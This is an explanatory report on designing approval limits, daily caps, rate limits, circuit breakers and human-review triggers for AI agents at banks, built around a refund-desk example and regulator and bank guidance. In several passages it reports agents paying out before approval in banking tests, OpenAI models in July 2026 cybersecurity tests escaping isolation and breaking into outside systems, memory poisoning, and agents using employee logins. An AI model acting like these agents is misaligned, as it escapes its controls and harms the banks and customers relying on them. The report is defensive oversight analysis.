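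The payment had passed a six-eye check, in which one person entered it, another checked it and a senior manager approved it. According to the trial judge's findings in 2021, staff had to fill in three fields in the loan software to keep the principal (the borrowed sum) inside the bank, but all three people thought that one field was enough. The software warned that money was about to leave the bank but didn't give the amount. The warning looked normal because the interest was supposed to leave the bank.

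If the two reviewers had each had an independent 60% chance of catching the mistake, both would have missed it 16% of the time. Because they shared the first employee's misunderstanding, their chance of catching it was close to zero, and a fourth person with the same belief would not have helped. One case isn't enough to tell how often this happens, and banks don't publicise the mistakes that a second signature stopped. But a bank shouldn't treat its reviewers as independent checks when they have learned the same procedure.

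Some lenders returned the money, but ten asset managers refused to give back about $500 million, and the trial judge ruled in their favour. An appeals court reversed that decision on 8 September 2022, according to Torys' *Revlon erroneous payment decision reversed on appeal* (2022). Until then, Citigroup had reason to think for more than a year that its loss was final. A bank estimating how much of a wrong payment it could recover should allow for the recipient fighting to keep the money.

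### How a bank can spot rubber-stamping

The FSB asked firms to look into reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends. It also wrote in its June draft that people who oversee AI need enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggested that firms assess whether their reviewers are effective and reward the quality of their decisions. Paying a clerk for every refund she reviews would encourage careless reviews, just as paying loan officers by volume encourages careless lending.

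The FSB also suggested investigating cases where reviewers' overrides point to a wider problem with an agent. JPMorgan Chase recommended reviewing how often people approve, modify, escalate and override an agent's decisions, because the patterns may show that the firm has chosen the wrong kind of oversight. It also wanted firms to use automatic controls where appropriate, since human review may have practical limits.

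A high approval rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping when the agent makes few errors. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of them, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors approves 99.7%. Over 1,000 refunds, the second reviewer would reject about three on average, with a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of rejecting none. An unbroken run of approvals would therefore give her supervisor little reason for suspicion until it reached about 1,000 reviews, which would take 17 working days at 60 a day.

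The supervisor can find out faster by planting mistakes. If she adds 20 wrong refunds to those 1,000, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate should find about 12, while one who does no better than Anthropic's testers should find about three. The planted refunds must include silent faults, because a reviewer who notices a missing receipt may still accept a forged one. The payment system must also hold back any planted refunds the reviewer approves.

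The time a case spends with a reviewer is a poor measure of how carefully they review it. In Yu and colleagues' study, the median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers wrote fewer comments. The reviewers probably left the code in a queue for longer rather than reading it more carefully. A bank would do better to record whether the clerk opened the receipt and the original transaction, and for how long.

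Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else recheck the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. If those steps don't raise the catch rate, the bank can give each reviewer fewer cases. On the refund desk, that might mean *raising* the agent's limit so that the clerks have time to examine the refunds that still reach them.

### When a lower limit is worth the cost

The argument for lowering the limit is strongest when the bank doesn't yet know the agent's error rate, p. A random sample of 3,000 refunds contains too few above $400 to show that the error rate on those is below about 10%. If the bank cautiously assumes 10%, a review breaks even at $6 ÷ (0.6 × 10%) = $100, so the bank should review every refund above $400. The sample would contain about 720 refunds between $100 and $400. If the agent handled all of those correctly and errors were independent, the upper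 bound on their error rate would be about 0.4%, and a review would break even only at about $2,400.

The evidence in this example supports a temporary limit of $400, not $100. One clerk would review 12 refunds a day at a cost of $72, and her reviews would also build up the record on large refunds that the bank lacks. But if she catches only 60% of errors, that record will understate the agent's error rate. If she finds no errors in n refunds, the upper bound on the error rate is 3 ÷ (0.6 × n), not 3 ÷ n. To show an error rate below 1%, she would therefore have to review 500 refunds without finding an error, instead of 300, which would take about 42 working days and cost $3,000. At a 1% error rate, a review is worth its cost only for refunds above $1,000, so the bank can then restore the $500 limit.

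The FSB's draft supports this use of a lower limit. It lists more intensive human oversight and restricting an AI system to lower-risk work among the controls a firm can use until its concerns ease, and says that in many cases these controls may be needed only until the firm deals with the underlying problem. To keep the limit temporary, the bank has to decide in advance how many clean reviews will be enough to raise it. Otherwise the $400 limit may last for years because nobody wants to be responsible for raising it.

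A lasting lower limit makes more sense where the loss is large and hard to reverse. Suppose an agent with a 0.2% error rate prepares a $2 million transfer to a new recipient. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors saves an expected $2,400, and a tired one who catches 5% saves $200, so almost any review is worth its cost. But the tired reviewer still misses 19 out of 20 errors, so the bank gains far more by giving her time and a clear view of the amount and the recipient than by adding another signature.

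Loans can meet the same test at much smaller amounts. Suppose that 2% of an agent's loan approvals are mistakes that lose the whole loan, that reviewers catch 20% of these mistakes, and that a careful review costs 2,000 rupees. The break-even amount is then 2,000 ÷ (0.2 × 2%) = 500,000 rupees, or 5 lakh. That is half the limit of KGB's least senior branch heads, so on these figures the bank should give the agent a lower limit than any branch head, even though its reviewers miss four in five mistakes.

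## Limits designed for agents instead of copied from staff

In the formula E = L × r × T, a staff approval limit sets only L, the largest single payment. The number of payments a day (r) and the time until somebody stops a fault (T) depend on how people happen to work. A bank that restructures its limits also sets r and T. The table lists five kinds of limit, the feature of human staff that each one replaces, and an invented setting for the refund desk.

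| Kind of limit | What it replaces | Setting on the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Total limit | The length of a clerk's day, which has room for about 60 refunds | $150,000 a day for all copies of the agent, and $1,000 a year per customer |
| Rate limit | The eight minutes a clerk spends on a refund | Ten payments a minute |
| Approval trigger | A clerk's sense that a claim looks odd | Near-identical complaints from new customers, among others |
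| Automatic stop | Colleagues and supervisors who notice trouble | Three errors in the day's rechecked sample |
| Record-based limit | Training, probation and promotion | A daily total of $30,000, then $75,000, then $150,000 |

### A daily total for the desk

The bank keeps the $500 per-case limit and adds a total limit of $150,000 a day. The agent pays out $96,000 on an ordinary day, so the cap leaves $54,000 to spare. If C is the daily total, the exposure becomes

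E = min(L × r, C) × T

where min means the smaller of the two amounts. If the bank needs two days to stop a fault, the cap cuts the exposure from $1.2 million to $150,000 × 2 = $300,000.

The cap also stops exposure from growing with the number of requests. If requests rose to 12,000 a day, exposure would stay at $300,000 instead of rising to $12 million, unless somebody agreed to raise the cap.

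A sudden fault would probably cost less than $300,000. An agent that paid $500 on every claim would reach the daily cap after 300 refunds, about two hours into the day, and its owner would investigate. If she kept it switched off until she found the cause, the loss would stop at $150,000. The cap is less effective against fraud that stays below it. When genuine customers claim their usual $96,000 a day, the agent could also pay up to $54,000 a day in false claims without exceeding the cap, or more than $1 million in 20 working days. The bank has to find that kind of fraud by rechecking refunds.

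All copies of the agent must share one daily cap, because ten copies with a separate $150,000 cap each could pay out $1.5 million a day. The payment system also has to reserve each payment against the cap before making it. Otherwise, with $600 left, two copies could each see room for a $500 refund and together overspend by $400. The cap should cover every way the agent can pay a customer, including goodwill credits as well as card refunds.

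A daily cap does little for loans, because the bank learns almost nothing about a loan from one day to the next. The lending agent in the earlier example could commit 12,500 lakh rupees in the 125 working days before borrowers first missed payments. A more useful cap would cover everything the agent has lent in the past 125 working days. If the bank set this cap at 5,000 lakh, the agent could average four loans of 10 lakh a day, and the bank would raise the cap only after seeing how the earliest loans turned out.

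### What happens on a busy day

Suppose a large shop charges thousands of customers twice, and refund requests double to 2,400 in one day, still averaging $80. Genuine claims total $192,000. The agent reaches its $150,000 limit after 1,875 refunds, about six and a quarter hours into the eight-hour day, leaving 525 customers waiting for a total of $42,000.

The bank could pass those claims to people, but at eight minutes each the work would take 70 hours, a full day for nearly nine clerks. A bank that has let its clerks go can't find nine by mid-afternoon. It could instead leave the claims until morning. If the next day brings the usual 1,200 requests, the agent will have 1,725 to pay, worth $138,000, and can pay them all without reaching the cap again. The halt would then delay payment to 525 people by one night, which most could accept, though a few might miss a bill.

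A manager could also raise the cap to $200,000 for that day, after comparing the extra claims with the shop's transactions to make sure they come from the shop's mistake. That check takes minutes, and if the claims turn out to come from 200 new accounts with no purchases, the cap will have kept the bank from paying them.

The bank can estimate how often this will happen by running last year's payouts through the proposed cap. Suppose genuine claims passed $120,000 on 15 days, passed $150,000 on three and never reached $200,000. A $120,000 cap would cut the two-day exposure to $240,000 but halt the desk 15 times a year, while a $200,000 cap would end the halts but raise the exposure to $400,000. On these figures, $150,000 is a reasonable compromise.

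Delay does more harm in other parts of a bank. If an agent that screens payments for fraud stops, the bank has to let payments through unscreened or hold them all. Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* reports that some US banks are therefore testing backup processes for fraud detection, loan processing and financial-crime reviews. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* credits this account to Reuters. The sources are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell which banks are doing this or how well the backups perform.

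### Limits on pace and running time

A daily total doesn't limit how quickly the agent spends it. If a broken counter made the agent issue refunds as fast as Knight Capital's program traded, about 1,500 transactions a second, 300 refunds of $500 would use up the $150,000 in a fifth of a second. With a limit of ten payments a minute, this would take half an hour, giving staff time to intervene. The desk normally makes 2.5 payments a minute, and five on the busy day, so honest customers would rarely notice the limit.

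The rate limit can't replace the total. Ten payments of $500 a minute, kept up for eight hours, come to $2.4 million.

Reuters' sources said US banks are also limiting how long agents can keep working and how much work they can do. An agent that kept paying refunds after a clerk would have gone home could approve 3,600 in 24 hours, two-thirds of them with no supervisor in the building. Restricting the agent to hours when someone can switch it off shortens T.

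Restarting an agent regularly may also help against planted instructions. JPMorgan Chase lists "persistent memory poisoning" among the risks that can emerge in use. In this attack, false information gets into the notes an agent keeps between tasks and affects its later decisions. If the bank clears those notes each night, an attacker has to plant the information again the next day. JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has said that in 2026 the bank plans to deploy agents that run by themselves for hours, but that longer-running agents aren't ready for corporate use because of security concerns, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

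### Conditions that send a case to a person

Total and rate limits treat every refund alike, whereas the clerk stopped when she saw the three similar complaints from new customers, even though each refund was under $500. An approval trigger is meant to reproduce that hesitation by specifying when the agent must ask for approval.

The limit could depend on how uncertain the agent is. The bank could have it rate its confidence, or decide each claim three times and escalate any claim where the answers differ. This catches mistakes the agent makes only some of the time, but misses those it makes every time with full confidence. Toles and colleagues found that consistent mistaken beliefs caused most of the errors in their banking test.

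Novelty is easier to define without relying on the agent. The bank's software can check whether

- the customer's account is less than a month old
- the complaint closely matches others from the past week
- the money would go somewhere other than the card that paid
- the desk has rechecked fewer than 300 claims of this type
- the payment system has already refused a payment on the same claim.

The last condition deals with an agent that responds to a blocked $2,000 refund by trying four payments of $500.

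A trigger can be much cheaper than a lower limit because it raises the error rate among the claims that people review. Suppose the trigger flags 24 claims a day, including four of the agent's six wrong refunds. One in six flagged claims is then wrong, so the break-even amount L* falls to $60, below the average refund. The reviews cost 24 × $6 = $144 a day, and reviewers who catch 60% of the errors save 4 × 60% × $80 = $192. The $100 limit in the earlier example cost $1,800 a day and saved $180.

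But a badly chosen trigger loses money. If the 24 claims include only one of the six errors, the bank spends the same $144 to save $48. The bank can find out whether its trigger is badly chosen by rechecking a sample of unflagged claims.

A cap on payments won't reveal wrong refusals, so they need a separate trigger for human review. The FSB listed "contestability", or letting customers appeal to a person against an AI decision, as a form of human oversight. On the refund desk, an appeal could send the claim to a clerk automatically. The bank would still need to check a sample of refusals, since some customers won't appeal.

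### Stopping automatically

An automatic stop, which engineers often call a circuit breaker, suspends the agent when a measurement passes a set level. The measurement could be the agent's daily total or the number of errors a clerk finds in the refunds they recheck.

Suppose a clerk rechecks 60 random refunds a day and the agent is stopped if she finds three errors. If the agent normally gets 0.5% of refunds wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of three or more in 60 is about 0.3%, so a false alarm will stop the agent roughly once a year. On a bad day when 5.5% are wrong, the chance is about 65%. Stopping at two errors would catch about 85% of bad days, but it would also halt a normally performing agent about nine times a year. The bank has to decide how many unnecessary halts it will accept. The clerk needs the whole day to recheck 60 refunds, so this stop shortens T to about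 a day at best, and the total limit has to bound the loss until then.

The FSB wrote in its draft that a "kill switch" can range from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the agent to people. The refund agent could alert its owner at $120,000 and lose the power to pay at $150,000, while continuing to read claims and prepare decisions. JPMorgan Chase suggested that firms check whether an agent can recognise that something it depends on has failed, avoid retrying repeatedly, and hand the work to a person or another process. An agent that resends a payment after a slow response may pay the customer twice.

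### Limits that rise and fall with the record

The bank can put an agent on probation, as it would a new clerk, by starting with a small daily total and raising it as evidence comes in. At $30,000, the most one clerk could approve in a day, the agent would pay about 375 refunds and 14 clerks would handle the rest. After 1,000 rechecked refunds with no more than five errors, the total would rise to $75,000, and the bank would need five clerks. After 2,000 with no more than ten errors, it would rise to $150,000. By then the upper bound on the agent's error rate would be about 0.85%, below the clerks' 1%.

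At 60 rechecks a day, the probation takes 34 working days. The clerks who stay on for it cost about $116,000 in wages, a large sum for a desk whose wrong refunds cost $960 a day when clerks ran it. The reason to spend it is the risk of a rare, large fault. An agent whose true error rate is 0.5% has only a 62% chance of making five or fewer errors in its first 1,000 refunds, so missing the target should lead to more rechecking before anyone concludes that the agent is unfit.

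The total should fall faster than it rises. An automatic stop could return the agent to $30,000 until its owner has explained the errors. The total should also drop when the agent gets a new model, new instructions or a new tool, because its record comes from the old version. But if the supplier changes the model four times a year, a full probation each time would cost more than $460,000. The bank could first run the new version on refunds it has already rechecked, which takes a couple of days, and then start it at $75,000 for 17 working days. This would cost about $31,000 in wages.

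Linking the total to the error count gives the agent's owner a reason to find few errors. In its draft, the FSB suggested that firms assign monitoring of an AI system after launch to staff who didn't design or develop it. On the refund desk, someone other than the owner should choose the sample and record the results.

### Why the agent's instructions are the wrong place for a limit

The easiest way to impose a $150,000 cap is to write it into the agent's instructions. That cap would hold only if the agent knew what every other copy had paid, added correctly, put the rule ahead of the customer's request, and ignored anyone who told it the rule had changed. In Rupawalla's banking tests, some agents put the request ahead of the rules and paid before anyone had approved.

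A bank can instead enforce the cap in the software that releases the money. The agent sends a request that names the claim, the amount and the recipient. The payment system looks up the agent's identity, the day's running total and what the customer has already received. It then pays the claim, refuses the request or holds it for a person to review. The cap still applies if the agent misunderstands it or a fraudster persuades the agent to ignore it.

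The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent is able to do, which depends mainly on the tools and systems it can use. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself when and how to act, which depends mainly on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. An approval limit should restrict the action-space, because writing it into the instructions only changes what the agent is likely to decide.

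In cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, exploited software flaws, and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. OpenAI said the models had fewer safeguards than its public products. One of Reuters' sources concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several large and mid-sized US banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems.

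The case gives little evidence of how often a refund agent would misbehave, because the models were being tested on their hacking ability. It also doesn't quite support the source's lesson, because the isolation that failed was a technical barrier. It therefore also shows the risk of relying on a single barrier outside the agent. A payment cap fails in the same way if the agent can edit the running total, find a password for the system that stores the cap, or pay through another route.

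The banks' response fits this reading. They are keeping passwords, activity records and security controls out of their agents' reach, and studying how to detect an agent that has begun to use an employee's login. An agent on the refund desk with a clerk's login could pay refunds that never counted towards its own total. JPMorgan Chase calls this general approach "zero trust". Its systems check each proposed action against the agent's purpose and authority, without automatically trusting the agent, the user, the documents the agent has read or other agents.

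### Singapore's checkpoint before each action

The most detailed public design for such a check comes from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. In July 2026 it published a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with banks and technology firms. Lawyers at Rajah & Tann Asia say the framework is needed because agents act too fast for people to intervene in practice.

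SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, the checkpoint verifies the agent's identity and authority, then compares the proposed action with the institution's controls and risk thresholds. It can approve the action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it through and flag it for monitoring. SAFR records the proposal, the rules applied and the outcome in a log that shows any later tampering.

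Flagging is useful for the refund desk. A slightly unusual claim could be approved at once and flagged for rechecking in the next day's sample, which gives the bank information without making the customer wait.

An institution can build SAFR by having the agent produce a record before each action it proposes, or by having a gateway intercept the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway looks safer for a bank that doubts its agent, because it doesn't rely on the agent to declare what it is about to do. Having the agent produce the records would be about as safe if the payment system refused any request without an approved record.

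SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is not regulatory guidance, a supervisory expectation or a prediction of future rules. Firms including Mastercard, Visa, Ant International and the Singapore bank OCBC contributed examples of its use, but Fintech News Singapore reports no figures on how many bad payments the checkpoint stopped.

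### What authorities and banks recommend

Official advice has moved from limits based on amounts towards limits based on conditions. The FSB's June draft suggested that firms require approval above a certain value, and define actions that an agent may never take and steps outside its original scope that need approval. According to CNA, the final October report asks for "clear, risk-based triggers" for human approval and calls more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final version, how closely people should oversee an AI system depends on the importance and risk of the use, and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability.

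A trigger based on value alone would miss the $80 refund to a suspicious new account. A risk-based trigger would catch it, but only if the bank has worked out what a risky refund looks like, which the FSB leaves to the bank.

IMDA's framework, which covers all industries, describes four levels of human involvement. At the lowest, the agent works alone and people may audit it afterwards. At the second, it needs approval only at critical steps, and IMDA's examples include a payment above a predefined amount. At the third, people approve every significant step, and at the highest, every step. IMDA also recommends that people approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, and advises organisations to introduce agents gradually because nobody can anticipate all the risks. The rising daily total on the refund desk is one way to introduce an agent gradually.

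JPMorgan Chase describes "escalation boundaries" that prohibit some actions, require approval by one or two people for others, and add extra controls to others. A bank could prohibit the refund agent from changing a customer's address, require approval for a refund to a different card, and allow a second refund in a week but flag it. JPMorgan says it is building these controls for more advanced future agents, and it argues against imposing one set of controls on every agent.

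None of these authorities gives a figure for a total, a rate or an error count. That is reasonable, since $150,000 a day would be far too high for a small desk and too low for a large bank's payments department. But a bank can therefore follow all the advice and still set a cap so high that it never stops anything.

### What automated trading already requires

Securities firms already work under compulsory limits of this kind. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010, requires brokers with access to a stock exchange to block orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, over a preset total for credit or capital. They must also block orders with implausible prices or sizes, and orders that look like duplicates. Each broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with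 the rule. The Commission later punished Knight Capital for breaking it.

The European Union's technical standards on algorithmic trading, which have applied since 2018, require maximum order values and limits on how many messages a firm sends to an exchange, much like a per-case limit and a rate limit. A firm must also count how many times a trading strategy has run, and after a set number its system must disable the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and their monitoring must raise alerts within five seconds. Before a new algorithm goes live, the firm must limit how many products the algorithm trades, how many exchanges it uses and the value of its orders.

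Nearly every limit proposed for the refund desk therefore has a counterpart in trading. The comparison works best for limits on money and pace, because a payment system can count dollars as easily as an exchange can count orders. It works less well for spotting bad decisions, because trading software can compare an order's price with the market price a moment earlier, while banks have no similar reference for checking whether a customer's story is true. Banks will have to work out approval triggers for refunds largely by themselves.

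Limits can still leave gaps, as they did at Knight and Citigroup. Knight had a cap, but nothing enforced it. Citigroup's limits on single orders stopped more than half of the mistaken basket, which is good evidence that hard limits can work, but its London desk had no limit on the basket as a whole.

### Fraudsters who learn the thresholds

A fraudster who knows a fixed threshold knows how much he can take. If he learns that the desk pays claims up to $500 and allows each customer $1,000 a year, he will file two $500 claims from each account he controls. To use the $54,000 left under the daily cap, he needs to file 108 claims from 54 accounts each day, or 1,080 accounts over 20 working days. The per-customer cap doesn't stop a well-equipped gang, but it makes the fraud far more laborious than filing every claim from one account.

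Fraudsters can find an agent's thresholds by testing it with different claims, which is easier when it treats similar claims alike. They may also ask the agent for its cap. If the cap is kept in the payment system and the agent never sees it, the agent can't reveal it when asked. Refusals still leak information, so the desk shouldn't tell customers which condition stopped their claims.

Random review is harder for fraudsters to avoid because it has no threshold for them to learn. Suppose the bank sends a random 2% of all claims to a clerk, whatever their size, which costs about $144 a day. If a gang files 100 false claims in a day and the clerk catches 60% of the ones she sees, the chance that she catches at least one is 1 − 0.988^100, or about 70%. The bank can often use one detected claim to find the rest by searching for the same receipt, device or wording.

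### Pressure to raise the cap

Each halt annoys customers, who will complain to the head of the desk. Ten increases of 10%, each of which seems harmless after a bad day, would raise the cap from $150,000 to about $389,000 and the two-day exposure to about $778,000, without anyone having decided to accept a loss of that size.

The European trading standards sensibly let a firm release an order that its controls have blocked only temporarily, for a specific trade, and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. A similar rule for the refund desk would make the $200,000 cap for the busy day expire that night and require approval from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on how fast refunds go out.

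The bank could also tie a permanent increase to faster detection. With the cap in force, the exposure is C × T, the daily cap multiplied by the number of days it takes to stop a fault. A manager who wants a $300,000 daily total can have it without raising the exposure if she shows in a rehearsal that the bank can stop a fault in one day instead of two.

### Complexity and missing evidence

Five kinds of limit are harder to run than one. They can interfere with each other. For example, if the rate limit delays a payment, the agent may retry it, and the retries may set off the automatic stop. Any of the controls can also fail without anyone noticing, and when a payment is blocked, staff may not know which control blocked it. Someone also has to keep the settings up to date.

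A bank doesn't need all five at once. The daily total provides most of the protection against sudden losses and is simple enough for an auditor to check in an afternoon, so a small desk could reasonably begin with the total, a few triggers and a tested way to switch the agent off. The FSB and JPMorgan Chase both want controls in proportion to the risk. The rising total is worth its $116,000 cost for a desk that could lose $1.2 million in two days, but hardly for an agent that waives $5 charges.

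The weakest part of the case for restructuring is the shortage of published results. The reports on US banks come from unnamed people who describe caps without giving amounts. Nobody has published a comparison of two similar desks, one with a staff limit and one with limits designed for its agent.

A bank can produce some of this evidence itself. It can replay a year of refunds with planted faults, such as an agent that pays every claim, and measure how much is paid out before each limit stops the payments. On a quiet afternoon, it can also lower the live cap to a few hundred dollars above the day's running total and check whether payments stop there. Tests like these cover only the faults that testers imagine, but they would have shown within a minute that Knight's cap did not stop orders.
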